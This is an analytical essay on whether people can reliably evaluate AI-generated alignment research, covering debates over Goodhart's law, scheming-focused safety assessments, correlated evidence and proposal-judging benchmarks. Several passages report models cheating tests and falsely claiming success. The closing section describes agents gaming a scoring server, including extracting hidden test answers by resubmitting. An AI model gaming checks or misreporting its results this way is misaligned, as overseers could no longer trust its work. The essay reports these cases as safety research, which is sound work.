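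The plan depends on the premise that evaluating alignment research is easier than generating it. If judging an idea took as much skill and time as having it, people would gain little from a model that produced a million ideas.

### The case for the premise

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) points out that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many areas of life. Most computer scientists believe there is a large class of problems whose solutions are quick to check but slow to find. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well. Shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build, and employers spend far less time assessing work than their employees spend doing it.

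Leike's evidence about research comes from an experiment at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, in which separate committees judged the same papers. The committees agreed on 77% of their accept-or-reject decisions, although Leike estimates that a paper takes about 12 hours to review and more than 1,000 hours to write.

That agreement is less impressive than it sounds. NeurIPS typically accepts about a quarter of submissions, so two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of the time. The committees were also reading finished papers, and reviewers in the experiments by Si and colleagues agreed much less about ideas alone. Still, Leike is right that reviewers learned something about 1,000 hours of work from 12 hours of reading.

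He also argues that human alignment research depends on the same premise. If nobody could recognise a good solution, a person who found one couldn't persuade anyone else to use it.

Leike acknowledges exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Where customers can't judge quality, as with nutritional supplements, poor products flood the market. He also leaves open how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world, for example when a reviewer must check a program without running it. An alignment agenda seems closer to a supplement than to a phone, because whoever adopts it can't easily tell whether it worked.

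### Proposals that only look good

The main objection appeared in the comments under Leike's first post, largely in an exchange between the alignment researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano. Wentworth argued that selecting alignment strategies that look promising to a reviewer also selects for strategies that fool the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

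Christiano replied that the size of the problem depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, recognising a good answer is far easier than producing one, even without a formal proof. In fields that rest on complicated judgements, the gap is much smaller. He placed alignment in the middle, with some kinds of work much easier to evaluate than others. Wentworth thought work in the first group of fields was easier to judge because those fields had precise definitions of what they studied, which alignment lacks.

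Another commenter illustrated the objection by supposing that 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals look promising to a reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ would work. Someone who picked a promising-looking proposal at random would then have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of finding one that works. But nobody writes proposals by picking at random, and Christiano pointed out that the same argument would make nearly all persuasive human research worthless. The commenter accepted that truthful researchers produce only a small and unusually good subset of the possible proposals. So the argument shows that looking promising isn't enough, but it doesn't show how often a particular researcher or model will be wrong.

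Christiano also thought that fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work when an evaluation is short, but that doing good work soon becomes easier when well-informed critics have time to look for flaws. A laboratory whose two senior researchers read forty pitches in a few days is doing short evaluations.

Leike agreed in the comments that people will eventually find it very difficult to tell good AI-generated proposals from ones that only look good. He thought it unlikely that unaided people could reliably avoid accepting bad ones, although he didn't rule it out for the first useful systems. He also explained why wrongly accepting a proposal matters more than wrongly rejecting one. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 would work. If reviewers approve nine of those and 5% of the other 990, they approve about 59 proposals, of which only 15% would work. Stricter reviewers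 might approve five that would work and one that wouldn't. Having the model write more proposals could make up for the five they missed, but it wouldn't reduce the share of bad proposals among those the lenient reviewers approve.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes measuring something like Wentworth's worry on simpler tasks, such as summarising text. OpenAI trained models to do well on a proxy, a stand-in for the true objective. Performance on the true objective typically began to fall after about as much optimisation as picking the highest-scoring of 60,000 answers. If the same threshold applied to alignment ideas, picking the best of 100 would be safe, but picking the best of a million would go too far. The threshold for research ideas could be very different, though, and a careful expert is harder to fool than the proxies in these experiments.

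### Easier is not the same as easy

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) made the argument again, using household goods as an example. He wrote that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find that it was worse than it could be in ways he hadn't noticed when he bought it. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't see. He expects people who delegate alignment research to get work with faults they don't notice, because they don't know what to look for.

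One commenter replied that Wentworth was arguing against the claim that checking is easy, while the plan only requires checking to be easier than doing the work. Someone who can't spot every flaw in a refrigerator is still much better off buying one than building one. Another commenter rejected Wentworth's account of Christiano's views.

Both sides have a point, because they want different things from evaluation. Evaluation only has to be easier than generation to save researchers' time, but reviewers deciding whether a powerful AI system is safe to use must also catch the errors that matter. In the comments, Wentworth argued that a single property that is essential to safety and hard to check is enough to block delegation. The premise that evaluation is easier than generation is probably good enough for a laboratory choosing pilot projects, which can tolerate many wrong choices, but it is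 a much weaker basis for trusting a finished agenda.

People may also have to do research before they can evaluate it well. In the 2022 exchange, a commenter guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption method, took only about 10% as much effort as learning to recognise a good encryption method. Alignment researchers may similarly have to do much of the hard work before they can judge a model's work.

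### What makes alignment research hard to supervise

The most detailed version of the objection comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine a series of increasingly capable AI agents, each of which works with human researchers to align the next. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). If that probability is high enough, the laboratory deploys the agent, which then helps to assess its own successor.

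Producing the assessment involves both crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or coding an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper implies, lack such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people immediately recognise a bus in a picture, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes the picture show one. On hard-to-supervise tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong, so people's approval doesn't show that an answer is correct. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travels through a substance called the aether.

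Capabilities researchers, who try to make AI systems more powerful, can usually measure something close to their true goal. They change the training, test the model and see whether it improved. Alignment researchers can't safely put a powerful AI system in a position to do serious harm and see what it does, so they have to use alignment proxies, such as honesty tests, measurements of a model's internal workings or experiments on weaker models. Judging what a proxy shows about the system they care about is a hard-to-supervise task.

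Suppose one of the laboratory's forty pitches is an AI-generated research agenda for making models honest. The first project is to build an honesty test, the second is to train models to score higher on it, and the third is to check whether the training works on larger models. A reviewer can check the code and see whether the scores went up. But the reason for funding the three together is the claim that a model with a high score will also be honest when it knows more than the people questioning it. That claim could be false even if all three projects succeed.

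As AI agents take over more of the research, people do less of the work that would help them notice such a gap. At first, people set the goals and judge what the results mean. Later, agents also propose research directions, invent the measures of success and assemble the safety assessment, while people review the results and decide where resources go. Bowkis and colleagues compare people at this stage to a funding body evaluating what a grant produced. They also list choosing which directions to pursue as a hard-to-supervise task, so people do even this remaining job badly.

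Science has progressed despite many such mistakes because later experiments exposed them. This works well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, a laboratory might discover that an assessment was wrong only after deploying a dangerous system.

### Why errors in AI research may be harder to spot

Alignment research written by people also contains errors, so the important question is whether reviewers would miss more errors in research written by AI. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that they would, but don't report an experiment comparing how well reviewers catch errors in each.

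There is good evidence that models make errors in research-like work. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false proofs and models that oversell incomplete work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time, though newer models have since replaced both. Many of these errors are fairly easy to catch at present, so while they show that models produce misleading work, they don't show that reviewers can't recognise it.

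One reason to expect hidden errors is that developers train models partly on people's judgements of their answers. This discourages the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Human researchers also want to please reviewers, but training puts more pressure on a model. The argument is fairly strong because OpenAI's experiments show that this kind of optimisation can go wrong on simpler tasks, but the size of the effect in alignment research is unknown.

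AI agents doing research may also make mistakes that reviewers aren't used to. As a hypothetical example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, and the model being tested could then work out what the researchers were looking for. A person would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not check for it. Once reviewers know about a mistake like this, they can check for it every time.

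A more speculative argument is that people may become unable to follow AI-written research. Future systems might rely on concepts that people don't have, or on patterns learned from more data than anyone could read. A laboratory could refuse to act on reasoning that nobody understands, but it might then have to reject a correct solution.

A more immediate problem is that agents can produce research much faster than people can read it, and reviewers under pressure will probably check each paper less carefully. Funders already face a milder form of this with applications. As the body of research grows, reviewers also have to track more possible connections between results, which makes correlated errors harder to detect.

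### Ten papers that count as two

Even if every paper is sound, a laboratory can go wrong when it combines them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that the next AI agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make a strong case. But if they all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are n results, each with an error of variance v, and the errors of any two results have a correlation of c. The variance of their average is

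v × (1 + (n − 1)c) / n

The average of m independent results would have a variance of v / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent results that the n correlated ones are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

For ten results with a correlation of 0.5, m = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8.

| Correlation between errors | Ten results count as | A hundred results count as | Most that any number can count as |
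|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, having agents write another ninety papers of the same kind adds almost nothing, and one paper that relied on different assumptions would be worth more.

Whether papers count as independent can greatly change a safety assessment. Suppose a laboratory starts with even odds that its next agent is scheming, and each paper alone would move the odds to 3 to 1 that it isn't. Ten independent papers would give odds of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. If the same ten count as only 1.8 independent papers, the odds are 3¹·⁸, or about 7 to 1, which leaves a 12% chance that the agent is scheming.

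Errors in human research are correlated too, because researchers share methods and fashions. But AI agents may also share the same training data, the same training process and even the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Their errors are therefore probably more strongly correlated, although Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate by how much. A laboratory can see that two papers use the same method, but it may not know about an assumption that all its agents picked up in training. The formula also treats every pair of results alike, but real correlations can involve whole groups of papers and can change suddenly when a more capable system breaks an assumption many of them shared.

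A reviewer could avoid some of this by basing the assessment on a few key papers. But if an agent picks them, the reviewer has to trust its judgement about which papers matter.

### Judging the research or the researcher

When research is hard to judge, a reviewer can look at where it came from. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, a reader can try to follow the physics, or can consider the authors' reputations and whether other physicists reviewed the book.

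Most judgements depend on both the output and what we believe about whoever produced it. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but the detail is convincing only because the detective thinks this suspect couldn't invent such a good story. The same alibi from a much cleverer suspect would be weaker evidence.

Reviewers of human proposals rely on how the work was produced more than they may realise. They usually assume that a colleague is trying to do good research and would mention a serious problem. This weakens Leike's argument that people must be able to judge AI research because they can judge each other's, since their judgement of each other's work rests partly on trust in the person. Funders that give more weight to an applicant's track record are likewise relying more on process and less on output.

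AI can help people evaluate outputs. For example, a model can break a problem into smaller questions, or two models can debate it in front of a human judge. In an early experiment that Leike cites, people found 50% more flaws with a model's help. But Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new string theory this way, however well the work was divided. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods assume the answers to the smaller questions are easy to combine, and that correlated evidence makes this difficult.

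To evaluate the process, researchers can study how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't. Carlsmith suggests training a model on easy physics problems and testing it on harder ones that people can still mark. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on problems too hard to mark. Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings for signs of its goals.

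The difficult step is the last one, from the hardest problems people can mark to the ones they can't. Bowkis and colleagues object that people can't directly measure whether good performance carries over to a task if they can't tell whether the model has done that task well. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet. A model's record on work people can check is useful evidence, but it gets weaker as new work becomes less like the work they checked. This also assumes that the AI doing the research isn't deliberately deceiving its supervisors. Deception would make both its research and the evidence about its behaviour less trustworthy.

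### Reasons for hope

Carlsmith is more optimistic than Bowkis and colleagues, partly because other fields face the same problem. A company that wants AI to design products or find cancer treatments also has to tell good work from work that only looks good. Companies therefore have strong commercial reasons to improve evaluation, and alignment researchers could use the methods they develop. But he notes that those methods may arrive too late, and that mistakes in other fields may do less harm. A company can usually repeat a failed training run, whereas a laboratory that trusts a flawed safety assessment may not be able to correct its mistake.

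His other main reason is that much alignment research is ordinary empirical science. In some of it, researchers try to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on tests. More of it resembles biology or physics, where researchers run an experiment, argue about what the result means and test the competing explanations. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can look inside the system they study and repeat an experiment as fast as a computer can run it.

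Carlsmith worries more about what he calls conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include identifying new ways AI could be dangerous and planning an overall strategy. Philosophers and forecasters evaluate work in a similar way, and their disagreements can last for generations. Carlsmith thinks safe superintelligence will require some conceptual work, but cautiously expects that building a trustworthy AI alignment researcher will mostly require ordinary empirical work.

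His division is useful, but a single agenda can contain both kinds of work. In the honesty agenda, training models to do better on the test is empirical, while the claim that the test measures the right thing is largely conceptual. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even work that seems well defined, such as automated testing, requires deciding what to look for and how to interpret what the model does. Carlsmith accepts that combining the evidence into a safety assessment is partly conceptual. So even when a large part of an agenda is empirical, its central claim may not be much easier to check.

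Empirical research could, however, show which evaluation methods work. Carlsmith suggests putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and testing whether those people can catch them with AI help. Researchers could also ask physicists who don't know string theory to use an AI system to reproduce recent results that weren't in its training data. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests on finished research and on tasks that only experts can judge. It would clearly be unsafe to rely on a method that failed these tests. A method that passed might still miss errors that no expert has recognised, but a laboratory would know how often its reviewers accept mistakes that somebody can identify.

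## How well researchers and AI models judge alignment proposals

A laboratory can't tell whether a new method improves its reviewers' judgement unless it knows how well they judge without it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how often alignment researchers agree on which of two proposals is better, and how often AI models agree with them. The study comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and its fellowship programme. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one experienced researcher's preference counts as the right answer.

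### How a model wrote the proposals

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that people had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship for research on AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 read the proposals and inferred questions that might have prompted them. One question was why defences that score well in tests keep failing against new attacks in real use. The researchers dropped questions that were vague or gave away the original idea, added some of their own, and ended up with 45.

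Opus 4.6 then wrote new proposals in response to each question:

1. It ran 20 times and wrote four proposals each time, usually with different summaries of earlier papers to read. This gave 80 rough proposals.
2. A model acting as grader kept the best of each four, which left 20.
3. A model scored each of the 20 by its resemblance to the closest of the 93 human proposals, as a rough measure of quality.
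4. An AI agent picked three that scored well and differed from each other, with people commenting on the variety.
5. The system expanded each proposal and cut it back to 200–250 words, ten times over, and kept the best version.

The result was 135 AI-generated proposals that had already passed several rounds of selection by a model. The three proposals for each question also shared a topic, a format and an author. Their similarity made the set hard to judge.

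### Ten researchers, alone and then in pairs

The ten reviewers came from MATS, a research fellowship, and Constellation, a research centre, and had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety research. They knew that a model had written the proposals. They were told to score each one from 1 to 5 as a mentor in the Fellows Program would. A 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, a 3 something a research fellow might suggest over lunch, and a 5 an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. About half of the scores were 1 or 2, and 14% were 4 or 5.

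Four researchers judged the proposals for each question. Each first worked alone, with 90 minutes for five questions (six minutes per proposal), and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, and each pair spent an hour discussing its disagreements over the same five questions. Afterwards, each researcher revised their own scores.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. This is a better test than agreement within a pair, because people who discuss proposals tend to converge, as the mock NIH panels did. The table shows how often people in different pairs preferred the same one of two proposals written for the same question. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

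| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The initial figure of 53% is barely better than guessing. If scores follow a bell curve, it can be converted into the reliability of a single reviewer, r:

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

r = sin(π × (0.53 − 0.5)) ≈ 0.09

That estimate is close to the 0.08 that Forscher and colleagues found for strong NIH proposals, but it is rough. With about 370 comparisons, a true value as high as 0.25 wouldn't be surprising. Grant reviewers typically have a reliability of 0.2 to 0.35, which corresponds to agreement of 56–61%.

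Overall agreement fell slightly after discussion, from 53% to 49%. It rose only among strongly confident judgements, from 59% to 68%. Perhaps talking to a colleague helped researchers work out which of their opinions they could defend, which made their "strong" ratings more reliable. The evidence for this is thin, because the 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons, half of them from one researcher, and the rise could be chance.

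Baig and colleagues also tested whether discussion does more than average out two people's errors. They took the strongly confident judgements made before the discussion and averaged each researcher's scores with their partner's. Agreement with outsiders was 57%, no better than without averaging. They conclude that discussion adds information that the separate scores don't contain.

That may be right, but this data was unlikely to show a benefit from averaging. If single scores give 59% agreement, the standard formula predicts about 61% for the average of two, and 44 comparisons are too few to detect a two-point gain. The gap between 57% and 68% is also only slightly larger than its standard error. A better reason to believe discussion helps is that it can correct a misreading, while averaging two scores only halves the resulting error.

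### What the researchers disagreed about

The researchers' conversations show how often such mistakes occurred. Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations, and Claude Fable 5 summarised 129 disagreements, listed their causes and assigned each disagreement a main cause. The share of disagreements attributed to each cause therefore depends on a model's reading of the transcripts.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
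|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will carry over to new cases | 23% |
| Different views on how much importance, feasibility and novelty matter | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
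| Other reasons | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or missing knowledge, which a short conversation can often fix. A laboratory could reduce the 21% by telling its reviewers in advance how much it cares about novelty. For example, one researcher liked a proposal to check directly whether attacks that bypass a model's safety training leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step. The two reviewers understood each other, but her partner thought the proposal lacked novelty and cited earlier research.

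Disagreements about how well a technique will work are different. More talking may not settle them, but an experiment sometimes can.

### From thousands of pairs to 92

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues considered every pair of proposals that the same researcher had scored, including pairs written for different questions. They kept a pair if the researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. The final set had 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals.

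They then checked the researcher's preference against scores from the other discussion pair. When two proposals addressed different questions, often no outsider had scored both, so they drew each proposal's score from an outsider who had scored it. Outsiders agreed with the benchmark's answer 77% of the time, excluding seven pairs where the comparison gave no clear preference. On the 50 pairs where one outsider had scored both proposals, they agreed 83% of the time.

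The filter did not depend on whether outsiders agreed, so the 77% is a real result, but it describes very clear cases. If the ten researchers had shared the work equally, each would have scored 54 proposals, giving 1,431 pairs per person and about 14,300 in total. The 166 pairs that passed the filter are just over 1% of those. A laboratory that picks four of forty pitches also has to compare proposals when a reviewer is unsure or the scores are less than two points apart, and the 53% is a better guide to those decisions.

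Even the 77% is somewhat uncertain. Four proposals account for 40 of the 92 pairs, and agreement on the other 52 was about 70%. Of the 92 answers, 38 came from one researcher's preferences. For 16 pairs, outsiders mostly preferred the proposal that the benchmark counts as worse. A model that always chose the proposal most outsiders preferred, and guessed where they were divided or had no view, would score only about 76%.

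### Nineteen models, mostly near chance

Baig and colleagues gave 19 models the researchers' instructions and asked them to predict which proposal in each pair a particular researcher had scored higher. Each model answered with each pair in both orders, and with and without the question that had prompted the proposals. The average of these answers determined its choice.

The scores ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Claude Fable 5. The table shows six of the models. Results for the two kinds of pair come from runs in which the model could see the question, except in the last column.

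| Model | All 92 pairs | 74 pairs from different questions | 18 pairs from the same question | Same 18, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% | 57% | 28% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 22% | 56% |

Only Fable 5 did better than chance by the usual statistical standard, and only narrowly. That result is weaker evidence because 19 models were tested. If 19 people tossed a coin for every pair, the best score would typically be about 60%. The models averaged 52%, and their scores varied about as much as the coin-tossers' would. The main results alone therefore don't show that any model can judge these proposals, or that any model is better at it than another.

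Some signs suggest that Fable 5's score wasn't just luck. With more reasoning effort, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both tests. Fable 5's 69% on pairs from different questions is also hard to explain by chance, although anyone who checks enough subsets of the results will find a high score in one of them.

The models' scores also depended heavily on how they were prompted. When Baig and colleagues asked the models for their own opinions instead of predictions about a researcher, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and overtook Fable 5, which stayed at 60%. Adding examples of the researchers' earlier judgements raised Kimi K3 to 66% but lowered Opus 5 to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to look up which techniques a researcher liked.

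One weakness is that a model's judgment can depend on the order in which it sees the two proposals. Swapping them changed the worst-affected model's stated probability by 25 percentage points on average. For Fable 5, the change was about 4 points, no more than when it answered the identical question twice.

The models also pay too much attention to the question. The instructions were to judge a proposal on its merits, not on how well it answers the question. But when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on how well they answered it, compared with 5% for pairs from different questions. Hiding the question improved the accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on average. Only 18 pairs shared a question, but in an ordinary funding call all the proposals respond to the same text. A laboratory that asks a model to rank them should probably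 try leaving the call out of the prompt.

The models may also detect qualities that researchers value without giving them much weight in their choices. When Baig and colleagues asked models separately which proposal was more novel, the answers tracked the researchers' preferences fairly well, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 for five leading models. But those models' overall choices were almost unrelated to novelty. They followed the models' judgments of which project was more important, which hardly matched the researchers' preferences. A laboratory might therefore learn more from a model's answer about novelty than from its overall choice, but this needs testing on new proposals first.

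Baig and colleagues conclude that models perform worse than researchers, but they compared models working alone with researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague. Before discussion, researchers who were strongly confident and rated the two proposals at least two points apart agreed with outsiders 59% of the time on pairs from different questions, and 46% on pairs from the same question. Those weren't the same 92 pairs, but the figures suggest that a researcher who spends six minutes alone with each proposal may be no more reliable than the best models. The newest model in the study came out in July 2026, and no scores for later models seem to be public.

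### Two AI-generated proposals in a real selection

In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-generated proposals in the real selection for the January 2026 Fellows Program. The people choosing didn't know that AI had generated them. The competing proposals came from researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety.

An earlier system had written 40 proposals on AI control, the study of how to keep AI systems safe even if they work against their developers. One of the researchers narrowed these down to three, and the other two researchers chose the final two. They put the text into the programme's usual format and made small style changes.

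One of the two proposals came last. It would have tested whether changing the format of a model's written reasoning, such as by splitting a question into parts, makes that reasoning a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer. The other proposal, on monitoring, came 37th of 74. Nobody noticed that a model had written the proposals.

This shows that an AI-generated proposal can reach the middle of a strong field without anyone suspecting its origin, at least after people have picked it from 40. It shows very little about how good such proposals usually are. If we picked two of the 74 places at random, both would be 37th or lower about 26% of the time, so the result is compatible with AI-generated proposals being as good as the human ones on average. It is also compatible with them being much worse. The result also doesn't show that reviewers can't recognise AI-generated proposals,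 because reviewers who recognise half of them would still miss both proposals a quarter of the time.

A larger comparison in the same study was even less informative. Researchers compared AI-generated proposals with human ones that a model had paraphrased, without discussion or confidence ratings. They preferred each kind about half the time, but they also agreed with each other only about half the time. Reviewers choosing at random would also prefer each kind about half the time, however different the proposals were. A laboratory that compares AI and human proposals should therefore check that its reviewers agree with each other before it concludes that the two are equally good.

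### Agreement is not success

Nobody carried out the 135 proposals, so the benchmark can't show whether the researchers' favourites would have produced better research. In the execution study by Si and colleagues, reviewers' scores for ideas alone were mostly poor predictors of how the finished projects turned out. A model that scored 100% on TASTE would reproduce the judgments of one group of researchers, including their mistakes, and one whose judgments differed from theirs might be a worse judge or a better one.

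How well reviewers judge proposals matters most for hard-to-supervise tasks. Some alignment failures, such as deception, are easier to study because, as Anthropic points out, researchers can measure progress with existing public benchmarks. No such benchmark exists for whether a proposal deserves funding, so every reviewer of the AI-generated honesty agenda, for example, might accept its central claim and still be wrong.

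TASTE also covers only short plans for empirical projects that two fellows could do in four months. It doesn't test whether anyone can judge a whole research agenda.

Baig and colleagues suggest using TASTE to check methods for training models' judgement, but not in the training itself. This is sensible because a laboratory that trained a model to write proposals these researchers prefer would be selecting for whatever persuades them, which is Wentworth's worry about delegating alignment research.

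### Judging arguments instead of proposals

Experts may agree more if they judge something smaller than a whole proposal. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) collects short texts that take a position on philosophy, AI safety and similar subjects, together with critiques of them. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, such as whether it attacks a central point, how successful the attack is and whether its claims are correct. The idea is that people who disagree about whether a moral theory is right can still agree on whether a particular objection to it is good.

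One text presents a supposed derivation of a moral duty from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so he ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection fails because reporting a belief doesn't mean endorsing it, and the moral claim enters with the second premise. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

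To test agreement, four to six people rated up to 52 critiques and then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. Each person's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, compared with 0.17 for GPT-5, the best model at the time. The comparison slightly favours the people, because the average includes their own revised ratings. Most of the large disagreements came from different interpretations of the text, and all but three shrank to 0.3 or less. On one critique, the raters ended up with similar ratings of its strength despite holding opposite views on its conclusion.

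The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other tests into a broader score, with the dataset worth 60% and the other tests 20% each. The first checks whether a model's opinions are consistent, for instance whether it ever rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. This doesn't require an expert to supply the right answers, but a model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. The second consists of multiple-choice questions about decision theory.

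Epoch AI explains that a model's score on the rated arguments is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. The experts' ratings are noisy, so the best achievable score is about 85, which puts the ceiling for the whole index at about 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91. Claude Opus 5 led in August 2026 with 73.6, and the best scores had been rising steadily since late 2024. But it got only 51% on the main version of TASTE. Judging arguments may be a different skill from judging proposals, or TASTE may be too small to detect Opus 5's skill.

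### Citations as the answer key

Researchers can score judgement against citations instead of asking experts for ratings. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) ranked 38 papers on training language models by how quickly they gathered citations, and asked models to compare short descriptions of the methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the ranking badly. The study didn't measure how well people would do. All the papers had also been published and cited at least 20 times, so the test couldn't show whether a model can identify an idea that won't work.

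Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, got much better results by training a model for the task. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The papers in each pair were matched by field and date, but one had clearly more citations. After training, a fairly small model picked the more-cited paper 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% and slightly ahead of GPT-5.4's 81.6%. It also did well on papers from after the training period, and the gains persisted for papers linked to the same researcher, so it hadn't just learned to recognise famous names.

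The two results conflict less than they seem to. Tong and colleagues used pairs with a large gap in citations, whereas *TastyBench* ranked similar papers that had all done reasonably well. Accuracy on clear cases, such as TASTE's 77%, is weak evidence of accuracy on close ones. Tong and colleagues' model also read abstracts, which authors write once they know their results and which a reviewer of proposals never sees.

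They then used a smaller version of this judge to train another model to propose ideas. Three AI judges preferred its ideas to those of the untrained model 81.5% of the time, but nobody carried out the ideas. Training on citations carries a further risk for alignment, because a paper based on a mistaken theory can keep collecting citations as long as other researchers believe the theory.

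## Testing part of an alignment agenda before funding the whole

Ratings and citations reflect what other researchers think of an idea. An experiment can show whether the idea works, but experiments have usually cost too much to run before a funding decision. AI agents have made some of them cheap. A laboratory that receives an agenda of several projects can now fund it in stages. It can have agents try part of the first project for a few days, without adding staff, and then decide whether to fund the rest.

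### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an open alignment problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A small, weak model labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and a larger, stronger model learns from those labels. The task is to find a training method that lets the strong model outperform the weak one. The weak model stands in for human supervisors, and the strong model for future AI systems more capable than them.

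The score is the share of the gap between the two models that a method closes:

performance gap recovered = (student's performance − teacher's performance) / (ceiling − teacher's performance)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model achieves when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and a new method gets the strong model to 75%, the method has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 0.75 of the gap.

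The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing findings and code. After five days and 800 agent-hours, they reached 0.97. The search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked to a server that scored them on the test data, so they were partly selecting methods that suited that data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that when the researchers tried the two best methods on new subjects, the best scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, the latter still about double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on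 code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They tried only that method, with a simple way of reading the model's preferences, so a better attempt might succeed.

In this project, the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. The agents did much worse when the team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. The second observation comes from informal development runs, but both suggest that a small test can correct the first impression someone gets from reading about research.

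### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge to see whether it worked. Others trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the version that happened to score best.

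In the most inventive trick, agents extracted hidden answers from the scoring server. An agent changed only its prediction for one test example and resubmitted. If the score rose, the new prediction was correct. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

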